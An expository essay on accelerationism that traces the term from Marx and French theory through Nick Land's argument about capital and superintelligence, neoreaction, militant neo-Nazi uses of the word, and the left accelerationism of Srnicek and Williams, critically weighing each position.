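# Accelerationism and the argument for maximum speed through a technological transition

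## What accelerationism is and where it came from

Accelerationism is a family of views in political philosophy, and more recently in the technology industry, which hold that societies should speed up the growth of capital and technology, or at least not resist it, to bring about a different social order. Accelerationists disagree about what that order is. Some expect a society beyond capitalism in which machines do most of the work. Others want a freer and faster capitalism, and the best known of them, the British philosopher Nick Land, expects capital to pass beyond humanity altogether. Nick Srnicek, who co-wrote the left-accelerationist manifesto of 2013, complained in Verso's *Beyond Endless Winter* that the term had become "useless; liable to mean anything to anyone".

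The name "accelerationism" came from a critic. Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist at the University of Chichester, gave the word its philosophical sense in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). He borrowed it from Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). According to the University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, Noys meant it as a criticism of 1970s philosophers who wanted to speed up market forces until capitalism fell into crisis, and arguments on blogs had already shaped his definition. Alex Williams, Srnicek's co-author, reproduced that definition in e-flux in 2013. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. On Noys's account, the philosophers he was criticizing replied that one must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself, an attitude he summed up as "the worse the better". His evidence was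 three French books: *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, *Libidinal Economy* (1974) by Jean-François Lyotard and *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) by Jean Baudrillard. All four authors had died by 2010, so they could not respond to the label. Land had not used the word for his own philosophy either, and the philosopher Vincent Lê points out in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026) that Noys's 2010 book does not mention Land by name.

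In 2013 Srnicek and Williams adopted the label for a programme they favoured, and Noys wrote a second book, *Malign Velocities* (2014), to oppose them. Noys has also changed his own definition. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he describes accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking in order to break through to a postcapitalist future. This definition drops both the crisis and "the worse the better". Taken literally, it would also exclude Land and the technology industry's accelerationists, who are not looking for a way out of capitalism, though Noys discusses both in the same essay. It seems safer to define an accelerationist more widely, as anyone who favours (or declines to resist) the faster growth of capital and technology for the sake of what comes after, although this groups together people who would strongly object to the association.

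### The texts behind the word

Accelerationists identified their precursors in retrospect, and some of the choices are a stretch. The earliest one usually cited is Marx's speech *On the Question of Free Trade*, which he gave to the Democratic Association of Brussels on 9 January 1848, after Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain. Marx accepted that free trade harms workers but, unusually, treated the damage as a reason to support it. He argued at the close that protective tariffs conserve the existing order, while free trade destroys it by breaking up old nationalities and driving the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme. Because free trade therefore hastens the social revolution, he would vote for it "in this revolutionary sense alone".

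If Bret Benjamin is right, that paragraph can't support a strong conclusion. In *Reflections on Marx's 'Speech on the Question of Free Trade'*, he finds that this ending lends revolutionary fervour to a speech that mostly develops other arguments, and that it would work better as the thesis of the *Communist Manifesto*, which Marx was writing in the same weeks.

Ten years later Marx made a different argument in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he never published, in a passage known as the "Fragment on Machines". He describes how capital takes over the worker's tool and transforms it, eventually into an automatic system of machinery that moves itself, with workers reduced to its "conscious linkages". On Marx's theory only labour creates value, yet automation keeps pushing labourers out of production, so capital erodes the source of its own profit. Production also comes to depend on the knowledge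 of society as a whole, which Marx called, in English, the "general intellect". Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the phrase to British campaigns for mass education in the 1820s, and takes Marx to mean that such knowledge would weaken capitalism's hold.

In the speech, sharpened class conflict ends capitalism, whereas in the Fragment machines do much to end it and remain afterwards for others to use. The Fragment is far closer to what left accelerationists later hoped for, and the standard anthology's editors regard it as Marx's most openly accelerationist writing. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, notes that some interpreters treat it as a theory of capitalism's breakdown. He argues that it rests on a misconception Marx overcame in *Capital*, which would mean that accelerationists who rely on it are using a draft Marx had moved beyond.

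Nietzsche's contribution is a single remark in a note published after his death in *The Will to Power*. He wrote that the levelling of European man is a great process that nobody should obstruct, and that "one should even accelerate it". He was writing about the growing sameness of modern Europeans, not about capital, and he welcomed it because he thought a higher rank of men could build on the levelled mass.

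Deleuze, a philosopher, and Guattari, a psychoanalyst, applied the remark to the market. They wrote *Anti-Oedipus* after the revolt of French students and workers in May 1968 had shaken the state and then subsided, and in it they ask what the revolutionary path might now be, if there is one. They consider the economist Samir Amin's advice that poor countries should withdraw from the world market, and dismiss it as a revival of the fascist "economic solution". They suggest that perhaps one should do the opposite and go further into the movement of the market and the dissolution it brings, because that dissolution has not yet gone far enough. One should "accelerate the process", they write, alluding to Nietzsche, and "we haven't seen anything yet". Later accelerationists quote this passage more than any other. It gives little basis for a programme, since much of it consists of questions and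 a "perhaps", and Deleuze and Guattari do not say in it what going further would require anyone to do.

Lyotard took this idea further than most were willing to. On a notorious page of *Libidinal Economy*, he claimed that the English poor of the industrial revolution enjoyed the work in mines and factories that hunger is usually said to have forced on them. They took pleasure, he wrote, in the wrecking of their bodies, the loss of the identity that peasant tradition had made for them, and the anonymity of the new suburbs and pubs. His underlying argument was that if workers' desires are already bound up with the factory, they have no truer self outside it to go back to. Critics of capitalism tend to suppose that such a self exists and would revive if capitalism stopped suppressing it. Lyotard offered no evidence of what the workers felt, and he later recanted the book.

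### Deterritorialisation and positive feedback

The vocabulary of *Anti-Oedipus* has outlasted most of its arguments. Deleuze and Guattari use "deterritorialisation" to mean the dissolving of fixed social forms, and "reterritorialisation" to mean their re-establishment in new ones. Lê illustrates both terms with food, among other examples. In a farming village, custom settles who grows food, who cooks it, and what people eat on which day and with whom. A market deterritorialises food by removing most of these customs. Wheat becomes a quantity with a price, which a stranger can buy for bread, for fuel or as a bet on next year's harvest, and anyone with money can eat strawberries in January. Firms then reterritorialise food by attaching new meanings to it in order to sell it, as with the farmhouse loaf made in a factory, the slimming diet, and the cheese allowed to carry a region's name. The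 next competitor starts to dissolve these meanings in turn.

Deleuze and Guattari held that capitalism dissolves fixed social forms and rebuilds them at the same time, so it never eliminates them entirely. Land kept only the first half of this claim, and much of the later dispute over accelerationism follows from that choice.

Land also translated deterritorialisation into the language of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that deterritorialisation is the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about, and that it is the opposite of negative feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns off the heating in a room that has become too warm. In positive feedback, a process's output increases its own input, so the process speeds up.

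Suppose a workshop has 100 machines that build more machines, and its stock grows by a tenth each year. It adds 10 machines in the first year, 11 in the second and nearly 24 in the tenth. It has about 259 machines after ten years, 673 after twenty and more than 11,700 after fifty. A neighbour who starts with 100 and buys 10 a year has 200, 300 and 600 at the same dates. The first workshop's growth speeds up without any outside push because its output goes back into production. Any real workshop would run short of steel, floor space or customers long before the fiftieth year, and it is an open question whether capital as a whole meets limits of that kind.

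### From Paris to Silicon Valley

Accounts of the movement usually count three waves, and Land himself remarks that it is old enough to have come in waves. The first was the French books of the 1970s, though Mackay and Avanessian (2014) note in *#Accelerate*, the standard anthology, that the writers later disavowed them. The second came from the University of Warwick, where Land and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. This collective mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and jungle music, and had broken up by the early 2000s. *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings, revived these ideas in 2011. The third wave followed, with the manifesto of 2013, the anthology, and a split into three branches. Left accelerationists want to take over technology and develop it beyond capitalism. Right accelerationism is Land's wish to free capital from democratic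 restraint, and unconditional accelerationists hold that nobody can steer the process. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came later and from outside the academy. Two pseudonymous Twitter users coined the name in 2022 for the view that competition and new technology, above all AI, will solve human problems if left to run.

The same few pages influenced both the left and the right. *Rocket Theory* (Raley and Samolsky, 2023) borrows an explanation from Jacques Derrida, who asked how far Nietzsche's texts were responsible for their use by the Nazis. Derrida answered that philosophy since Hegel addresses itself to the future, so either side can take up any such work, and there can always be a Marxism of the right. A simpler explanation may be that these writers share the idea that capital dissolves settled ways of life and that this cannot be reversed. That idea leaves open where the process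 ends and who should control it, so a socialist and a monarchist can both accept it and answer those questions differently.

### The worse the better

In their *Introduction*, the anthology's editors, Robin Mackay (now Maya B. Kronic) and Avanessian, say accelerationism aims to speed up capitalism's tendency to uproot and abstract, rather than wait for capitalism to die of its contradictions. They reject the common view, encouraged by Noys's phrase of 2010, that it means making life harder for the poor until they revolt. In a 2014 interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, Mackay called the "acceleration of contradictions" an erroneous view that none of these authors advocate, and cited Deleuze and Guattari's line that nothing ever died of contradictions. Velcro City's *Them's the brakes* argues that Deleuze and Guattari were attacking Marxists who expected things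 to get so bad that the system would give way. That makes them unlikely authorities for anyone who wants to bring that point nearer.

The denial is slightly overstated, because "the worse the better" probably does fit one strand of accelerationism's ancestry. Marx's 1848 speech recommends free trade because it sharpens class conflict, and Land lists the speech among accelerationism's forerunners. Avanessian, Mackay's co-editor, has said elsewhere that all accelerationist thought sets out to counter capitalism's contradictions by aggravating them. But the phrase doesn't describe what Land or Srnicek and Williams want. Land values the growth of intelligence that he thinks capital brings about, while Srnicek and Williams want people to work less and live better.

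The word's other common use has much less to do with these ideas. Since the late 2010s, neo-Nazis have called themselves accelerationists, meaning they hope to bring down society through murder and sabotage and build a white ethnostate in its place. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to "accelerationism" as a tactic. Lê recounts in Aeon that in August 2024 the head of Australia's security agency named accelerationists among the threats behind a higher terrorism alert, and had to explain to his interviewer what they were.

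Researchers call this militant accelerationism. The idea is older than its name. American neo-Nazis were already urging terror to bring about collapse in the 1970s, and James Mason spread the doctrine in his newsletter *Siege*, which a web forum revived in the 2010s. The word probably reached neo-Nazis through Land's later turn to the anti-democratic right, whose online circles overlapped with theirs. Noys compares their method to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when the far right staged violence in the hope that a frightened public would accept authoritarian rule. Both kinds of accelerationist think the present order is beyond repair. But the militants have no interest in making markets or technology grow faster, and they urge attacks on the power grids that both depend on.

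## Nick Land's case: capital as an intelligence that accelerates itself

Much of accelerationism's vocabulary comes from a few people at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. One of them, Nick Land (born 1962), taught philosophy there from 1987 and made accelerationism's boldest argument. In the spring of 1994 he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at Virtual Futures, a conference on campus, to an audience still tired from a rave the night before. He opened by announcing that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth, and few people at the time knew what he meant. The New Yorker described the occasion in an article that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

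Members of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which he and Sadie Plant founded the next year, similarly thought that self-regulating and self-amplifying processes underlay genetics, markets and thermodynamics as well as computers. According to Prospect, they also regarded government, academia and the established sciences as stifling. The university disliked the group. According to Blaze Media, Plant left academia in 1997 to write, and Land resigned under pressure the following year and moved the group to a flat in nearby Leamington Spa. Land had a breakdown after a period of heavy amphetamine use, and later reappeared in Shanghai as a journalist and editor of travel guides.

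Land's argument is scattered across more than twenty years of essays, from "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown" to "Teleoplexy" (2014) and the 2017 introduction. It has several steps, some much better supported than others.

### From trade to machine intelligence

It starts with trade and industry, which Land writes in the 2017 essay "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". A merchant who finds a distant market for cloth can afford a better loom. The loom makes more cloth than the town can wear, so he needs more markets, and ships and credit to reach them, and the profits pay for the next loom. This is positive feedback, because each activity expands the other. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land explains to Lê why nobody stopped it. The city states of northern Italy could not agree, so a military engineer could take his invention from one to another, and any city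 that refused it gave its rivals an advantage. Land says capitalism has exploited failures of coordination ever since.

In *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014), Land goes further and argues that technology and economics are barely distinct. He draws on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought of capital as a roundabout way of producing. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to knit a net eats less that week and more afterwards. His week's work is both saving, which is economic, and toolmaking, which is technical, and the two are inseparable. Land calls the combined process "techonomic" and defines acceleration as the way capital accumulation is structured in time.

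But the fisherman could just as well belong to a commune. The example of his net shows that better tools require people to put off consumption, not that they require private owners or markets. Land closes this gap in 2017 with a definition. He writes that anything that can consistently feed acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". A socialist economy that grew ever faster would then count as capital too, so the claim can't be wrong, but we learn little about capitalism from it.

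Bitcoin is a better example for Land because its economic and technical sides are hard to separate. 421's *Nick Land* quotes his book *Crypto-Current*, where he says that people who exploit Bitcoin's economic opportunities automatically reinforce its technical operation. People run computers that check and record transactions because the system pays them in bitcoin. The more they want the money, the more computing power protects the ledger, and a safer ledger makes the coins more attractive to own.

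The next step in Land's argument is that markets think, or do something close to it. Friedrich Hayek, the economist to whom Land feels closest, gave the standard account in 1945. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. In that sense a market computes something, since the manufacturers adjust together even though no planner could have collected what each of them knows about his own business. Land takes the comparison literally. In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, thedangerousmaybe describes Land's fundamental thesis as the claim that capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans in practically every intellectual task) comes into being.

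Land stretches Hayek here, since Hayek was describing how people with their own purposes coordinate. Ludwig von Mises, the other Austrian whom Land admires, rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine, because he traced everything in it back to somebody's decision. Land needs a reason to think these decisions no longer steer the market as a whole.

Lê offers an argument in the interview, and Land agrees with most of it. A firm that spends its profits on its owners' comfort will lose to a firm that spends them on better machinery. Competition therefore pushes every firm to treat the means of production as an end, even if nobody wants growth for its own sake, and prices and profits select the machinery that works. Lê compares this with "instrumental convergence", the thesis among AI safety researchers that an intelligence with almost any goal will seek power and resources because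 they help with nearly everything. The argument from competition seems to me the strongest part of the case, though it doesn't settle how fast the process runs or whether it meets a limit.

Land thinks the process needs people only for a time. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master", he wrote in 2017. He relies on I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who predicted that machines would design better machines and surpass human intelligence. Ray Brassier, a philosopher who studied at Warwick and co-edited Land's collected writings, doubts that capital can do without us. *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (Lê, 2018) quotes his remark that traders, managers, workers and shoppers are capitalism's "indispensable support system". Land would presumably reply that automation can replace them. On a visit to San Francisco in early 2026, he was particularly taken with an executive who was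 working to replace himself with software at Numerai, a hedge fund that uses AI to make its trades. But Numerai still has human owners and investors, and Land has not explained who would buy what a fully automated economy sells.

### What he drops from Deleuze and Guattari

Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism must keep rebuilding some of what it dissolves, because it still organises production through the family and the state, and society would break down without them. They associated complete deterritorialisation with death and treated it as a limit that capitalism never reaches. In their next book on the subject, *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), they advised caution about how much of one's life to dissolve at once.

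Land drops Deleuze and Guattari's limit and their caution. When Lê asks him about this in the interview, he answers that the two men have "absolutely zero authority" for him, and that he loves them insofar as they are accelerationists. He can fairly use half of a theory if that half is true. His forecast needs history to have a destination, and there is no obvious one if every fixed form that capital dissolves returns in some other shape. The omission also lets him treat states, nations and families as obstacles outside capital, where Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism kept reviving them for its own use.

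Land can then explain away almost any setback. When a government rescues its banks, Deleuze and Guattari can say that this is how capitalism survives, but Land has to call it interference. If capital slows down afterwards, he can blame the interference.

Land has since partly restored the missing half. He tells Lê that capital's accelerating core always comes with an opposing force, which he calls containment, though he isn't sure whether this is the same as reterritorialisation. On this view, human societies normally prevent capitalism, and its escape is a kind of social failure. His main example is China, which he says was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism" for centuries and might lock it down again if it had no rivals. This history is more plausible than the one in the 2017 essay, but it makes capital's runaway acceleration depend on a balance of forces that could shift.

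### Hyperstition

In "Machinic Desire", Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Taken literally, this requires effects to come before their causes. A more modest reading relies on what the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit called hyperstition, a fiction or belief that helps make itself true because people hold and spread it.

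Suppose a company has 100 million shares and makes a profit of $50 million a year. If investors pay twenty times profit, each share costs $10. A story then spreads that the company will dominate its industry, and the share price rises to $50, although nothing has changed at the company. It can now raise $1 billion for a factory by selling 20 million new shares. At $10 it would have had to sell 100 million, to people who saw no reason to buy. The factory opens and earns $300 million a year, which raises total profit to $350 million. At twenty times profit, each of the 120 million shares is now worth about $58. The investors who paid $50 were right, but only because enough of them bought at that price to fund the factory.

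The belief worked because it led people to act in ways that could make it true. If the factory had failed, the price would have collapsed. A rumour that the company owned a gold mine might have raised just as much money, but it would not have put any gold in the ground. The same mechanism can push prices down, since people who expect a currency to fall will sell it, which makes it fall. The sociologist Robert Merton had already described this in 1948 as the self-fulfilling prophecy, using a bank run as his example. The Warwick group added an interest in fiction as a source of such beliefs.

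Applied to AI, it gives Land's slogan a sensible meaning. Investors who expect superintelligence pay for the chips and laboratories that might produce it, so their forecast shapes the present without anything travelling backwards in time. Their success still depends on whether superintelligence can be built.

Land himself goes further than this. In Sobchak's October 2025 Spectator interview, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, he says that the interesting questions concern providence and retrocausality, and that much of his writing feels as if it came from the future. He also describes a Canadian psychology professor whose students invented a religion, performed its rituals and began to report strange coincidences. Land concludes that people can receive messages from outside. A simpler explanation is that the students had primed themselves to notice coincidences,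 which would be an example of hyperstition that requires no outside source.

### The Dark Enlightenment

Land's long 2012 online essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*, gave a name and a philosophical basis to neoreaction, a movement of anti-democratic bloggers. Its main source was Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug.

The argument against democracy is that politicians hold office for a few years and have to please voters to keep it, so they spend on consumption what society could have invested in technology. Land calls this "looting the future". Anyone who owned the state outright would lose money by running it down, so they would have a reason to look after it. Yarvin therefore proposed "neocameralism", under which a company owns the state and appoints a chief executive to run it. Residents would be customers who pay rent, and the company would govern well in order to keep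 them and charge them more.

Land told Lê that Yarvin's most important idea is "sovereign property". Ordinary property rights last only as long as a political authority permits them, so a libertarian who wants secure property has to rely on the state's goodwill. Sovereign property needs no such permission because its owner can defend it. Yarvin also wanted informal power to be officially recognized. If a newspaper can ruin a company by influencing politicians, he would give that power a price and make it tradeable.

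Equality enters the argument through the Cathedral, Yarvin's name for the universities, media, non-profit organisations and bureaucracies that he thinks really decide what a democracy does. Land accuses them of obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", in a phrase quoted by d'Ancona. Lê reads Land as claiming that these institutions hold human equality as a dogma and punish doubt as heresy, not as claiming that races are unequal. That reading is generous, given that Land has elsewhere discussed what he calls "hyper-racism".

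Under this proposal, an owner with a long horizon may invest more than a politician, but he can also pay himself dividends, and residents can discipline him only if he lets them leave and somewhere else takes them in. Handing the state to an owner also seems at odds with wanting a process that nobody controls. A chief executive who thought that superintelligence would take his company from him would have good reason to forbid it, and more power to do so than any elected government. Land's account of the Italian cities suggests that rivalry between states matters more here than who owns each one.

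### Why he turned right

Lê thinks Land changed less than he seems to have. In Aeon, Lê traces Land's shifts to a lasting desire to attack the human habit of treating reality as if it revolved around us. Around 1988, Land looked to a revolutionary insurrection against capitalism to break that habit, but by 1993 he thought capitalist technology would do it better. Democracy then became an obvious target because it exists to serve what people want.

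Land himself traces neoreaction to disappointment. He tells Lê that it began with "the tragedy of libertarianism". In his account, libertarians knew how capitalism should work but had no way of getting anyone to adopt it. To both Land and the investor Peter Thiel, politics appeared to be destroying capitalism by spending its output on other things.

Others see a break between Land's early and later work. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, points out that Land has described his early texts as belonging to "another life", under the influence of amphetamine, and finds that he later imagines a different future. Brassier told the Guardian in 2017 that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to holding standard reactionary views. The e-flux essay *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* connects neoreaction with the fear, which Thiel expressed in writing about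 global terrorism, that democracy and equality had left the West vulnerable.

Lê's explanation accounts well for Land's hostility to democracy, but less well for some of his other political views. Land praised the war on terror in the 2000s, and in the Spectator interview he calls himself a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist" about immigration because he likes liberalism. Someone who cared only about inhuman intelligence would have little reason to worry about immigration to England. Land might answer that capital grows best in liberal societies of the English kind, and he has argued something close to this. Still, he seems to have acquired some ordinary political attachments that his philosophy didn't require.

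### Land on present-day AI

The arrival of large language models has made Land more cheerful about capitalism. He now tells Lê that neoreactionary despair was "a bit overstated", since politics evidently had not destroyed capitalism. American companies built these systems under an elected government rather than a company-state, so democracy can't have been as strong a brake as he thought when he wrote *The Dark Enlightenment* in 2012.

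He also agrees with Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". If capital is already an artificial intelligence, then taxes, regulation and central planning are all attempts to keep it friendly. The comparison only works for someone who accepts the earlier steps of Land's argument. A safety researcher who wants to test a model before its release may not object to markets at all.

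jamie247, in *The AI Trilemma*, summarises another part of the interview, in which Land finds a contradiction in current thinking about AI. People say that advanced AI will inevitably destroy humanity, that we may already live in a simulation, and that our choices about AI are decisive. He accuses Elon Musk of something similar in the Spectator, for fearing superintelligence while believing that one is probably simulating us. The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Those who warn of extinction usually mean that it would follow if people built such a system without adequate safeguards, which leaves the decision open until then. And people inside a simulation could still die in it.

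Land's tone about acceleration varies. In October 2025 he told the Spectator that even cautious people were talking about human-level AI by 2027, and that acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He said that nobody can command the process but one can move with it, which is close to unconditional accelerationism. A few months later, the New Yorker reported that he was in San Francisco, thrilled by what the technology companies were doing and speaking of "holy, holy, holy capitalism". About a hundred people came to a party in his honour, and many of the young guests who gathered round him afterwards said they worked for AI companies. When the musician Grimes told him she felt an urge to make it all stop and see beauty more, Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

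### Why welcome it?

Land's predictions could all come true and the result could still be a catastrophe. Good and Vinge meant their forecasts partly as warnings. Lê says that academics often ask him whether he favours acceleration, and that he dismisses the question as beside the point. Land agrees with him, but Land plainly takes sides. In a passage that Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes from Aeon, Lê writes that the prospect of nothing human surviving is joyous for Land, who is committed to "an absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real".

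The reason goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that the human mind supplies the framework of its own experience, including space, time and categories such as cause. We know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. Land thought this made reality revolve around human beings. In his 1992 book he denounced "the vulgarity of anthropomorphism", and he took death, where our thinking stops and reality carries on, as proof that reality exceeds what we can think. On this view, a superintelligence could understand more of reality than we can, because it could think without our categories. If knowledge of reality matters most and humans stand in its way, then replacing them is a gain.

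Land gives little reason to accept the first of those premises. Many people value knowledge for its own sake, but hardly any value it above everyone's life, and his scorn for human self-importance doesn't show that they should. Brassier shares that scorn and draws a similar lesson from the fact that the Sun will eventually burn out. If the purpose is to learn that the universe was not made for us, we can already learn that from astronomy, without anyone having to die or accelerate anything.

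Brassier has also asked how Land could know any of this. If human thought always misrepresents reality, then Land, who is human, can't know that reality is at bottom a chaotic dissolving force, or that capital resembles it. Brassier says Land avoided the question by turning to practice and judging actions by whether they intensified the process, instead of asking whether the theory was true. That leaves him with no grounds for saying a machine would be closer to the truth than we are.

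The machine would have a similar problem. Any intelligence has to sort what it receives, and a superintelligence would do this with categories that came from its own design, training and sensors. It might discover far more than people ever could, but by Kant's reasoning it would still know things only as they appear to a mind of its kind, not as they are in themselves. Land could then promise a wider view in place of ours. Someone might prefer that, but they would be choosing more knowledge over living people, and that choice has to be weighed against everything else people value.

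## The left accelerationist case: technology freed from capital

Left accelerationists share Land's interest in where technology is going, but they want it to serve people and think capitalism hinders this. Mark Fisher, a cultural critic who had belonged to the Warwick group, was an early influence on them. His essay *Terminator vs Avatar* began as a talk in London in 2010 and appeared in Urbanomic's 2014 anthology. It discusses *Libidinal Economy*, the book over which Lyotard lost many Marxist friends.

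### No way back

Fisher quoted Lyotard's page on the English workers and asked for a show of hands from anyone who wanted to give up the suburbs and pubs for the mud of the peasantry. His title contrasts two James Cameron films, *The Terminator* and *Avatar* (2009). *The Terminator*, with its machines from the future, stood for Land. In *Avatar*, a forest people who live in harmony with nature defeat a mining company, but Cameron needed some of the most advanced digital effects of the day to film them. Fisher concluded that capitalism sells the longing for a lost wholeness, so that longing offers no escape from capitalism.

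Fisher reasoned that if nobody wants to go back, the way out of capitalism has to lead through what capitalism has made. "Marxism is nothing if it is not accelerationist", he wrote, in a line that *We Still Have a World to Win* connects with his 2012 essay "Post-Capitalist Desire". The Conservative politician Louise Mensch had mocked the Occupy London protesters for queueing at Starbucks. Fisher replied that Starbucks is generic and uniform, which is what people used to say of communism. He suggested that its customers are paying for a shared place that is neither home nor work, out of a "thwarted desire for communism". A left that could provide such places would have something better to offer than disapproval. This is a guess about what the customers want, and it presumably doesn't hold for all of them.

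Fisher admired Land as an opponent. *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (This Cage Is Worms, 2013) reproduces a passage in which Fisher mocks academic Marxists for giving papers about antagonism and then going to the pub, and contrasts them with Land, who tried to live by his theory at the cost of his sanity. But Fisher thought Land's forecast had failed, because capital had kept its human face and culture had slowed down. In *A social and psychic revolution of almost inconceivable magnitude* (2013), he complained that even the most contemporary radio station played only what one could have heard in the 1990s.

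Someone could reject the peasant village in Fisher's show of hands and still prefer the regulated capitalism of the 1950s, with its strong unions and secure jobs. Srnicek and Williams rejected that option in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published by Critical Legal Thinking. They argue that those jobs gave mostly male workers security in exchange for a lifetime of boredom, and that the system relied on colonies abroad and the subjugation of women at home. They also think the conditions that made that system possible no longer exist.

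### What the manifesto claims

The manifesto begins with climate change, financial crisis and a left that has no plan for either. In *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Wark praises it for raising climate change by its second paragraph, but finds it rather old-fashioned in some ways.

Left accelerationism's central claim is that capitalism has begun to constrain technology, or at least to direct it towards needlessly narrow ends. Srnicek and Williams cite patent wars and the endless reissue of slightly better gadgets. They also note that work has spread into the rest of life, although Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day. These examples are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the complaint that only gadgets improve is much less convincing now that private companies have built today's AI. The complaint about narrow ends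 is more convincing. A company earns more from a pill that patients take every day for life than from an antibiotic that cures them in a week, so it has reason to neglect the antibiotic.

Srnicek and Williams's criticism of the left came partly from experience. Srnicek took part in student occupations and Occupy London, and he recalls in Salemy, Srnicek and Williams (2015), *Speed Trials*, that he wanted to know afterwards why so much mobilisation had changed nothing. In the manifesto, he and Williams blame "folk politics", a preference for local, direct and leaderless action. An assembly in a city square can't set mortgage rates or reroute a container ship. They would rather copy the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of free-market intellectuals who spent decades developing ideas before governments adopted them. They also want popular control of the media and an alliance of people in insecure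 work.

Williams and Srnicek also say that secrecy, hierarchy and exclusion have a place in effective politics, and they define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", instead of by votes or assemblies. This is the least reassuring part of the manifesto, because they call for collective control over whoever is in charge but don't explain how it would work. Without a vote, people have no obvious way to remove planners who serve them badly.

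Srnicek and Williams want to take over existing infrastructure rather than destroy it. A parcel company, for example, uses routing software to fit more deliveries into each driver's shift. A cooperative could use the same software to finish the old number of deliveries sooner and send drivers home early. Other technology is harder to repurpose. Software that times warehouse workers' toilet breaks is of little use to anyone but their employer.

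### Project Cybersyn

Their main example of planning is Project Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, describes a national network of telex machines linked to a single mainframe computer, with software to check factory performance, an economic simulator and an operations room. In Beer's design, a textile mill would regularly send in figures such as raw cotton, output and absences. The software compared them with the usual range and warned the mill's managers if something looked wrong. The warning went to the officials above them only if the managers failed to fix the problem in time. Beer hoped this would leave factories most of their independence and save the government's attention for problems that nobody lower down could solve.

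In October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike against Allende, the telex network helped officials direct the few lorries still running. Cybersyn's simulator and operations room never got past an early stage, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Srnicek and Williams attribute its failure to political and technological constraints. That explanation is reasonable, but an unfinished system can't show that planning would have worked. Cybersyn better supports the narrower claim that a planner need not issue every order from the centre.

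Hayek would still have doubted that the planners could learn enough from the figures, since much of what a good manager knows is never expressed in numbers. Srnicek and Williams accept that nobody can predict a complex economy exactly. They want planners to estimate a range of likely outcomes, act, and adjust as they learn. Williams compares this with *mêtis*, the Greek word for the cunning of someone who works with the tendencies of his material.

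### Speed and acceleration

Srnicek and Williams accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In physics, a car that rounds a bend at a steady thirty miles an hour is accelerating because its direction changes. Srnicek and Williams likewise tie acceleration to direction. They say capitalism moves fast, but only within limits "that themselves never waver", because every innovation has to serve further accumulation. Acceleration, for them, is "navigational", which means a society can explore different destinations and choose among them.

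Williams connects this with two ideas of freedom. Land wants negative freedom for capital, meaning freedom from human interference. Williams wants positive freedom, the ability to set one's own aims and reach them. He follows Kant in thinking that people become free by living according to rational rules instead of impulse. A society with only negative freedom might get faster phones every year without collectively deciding whether it would prefer a shorter working day.

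The distinction makes sense, but it supports choosing a direction more than it supports going faster. In physics, a braking car is also accelerating, and on Williams's definition a society that deliberately slowed down might also count as accelerating. The manifesto's case for speed rests instead on a wager that existing science has great unused potential, and on the claim that the left needs technology to win social conflicts.

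Williams also borrows a technical objection to Land from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Computers work in discrete steps and round off their measurements, whereas small differences in a continuous natural system can grow into large ones. Williams infers that Land's computational machinery can't produce the future Land expects. This is unconvincing, because a process can accelerate out of control even if no person or computer models it exactly.

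### Inventing the Future

Srnicek and Williams turned the manifesto into a programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They kept its attack on folk politics and its plan to build influence over decades. They made four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income, and an end to the belief that people must earn their living through work. They largely dropped the word "accelerationism", explaining in a note that it had gathered too many competing meanings. They added that they had not abandoned its principles as they understood them.

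The demands are meant to reinforce one another. Suppose a cleaner earns £1,500 a month and starts receiving a basic income of £1,000. She can afford to refuse night shifts. Her employer has to pay more for them, make them less unpleasant or buy a machine that does the cleaning. If he buys the machine, society needs less human labour and can shorten the working week. Srnicek calls basic income a "bootstrapping mechanism" because it strengthens workers, who can then demand more.

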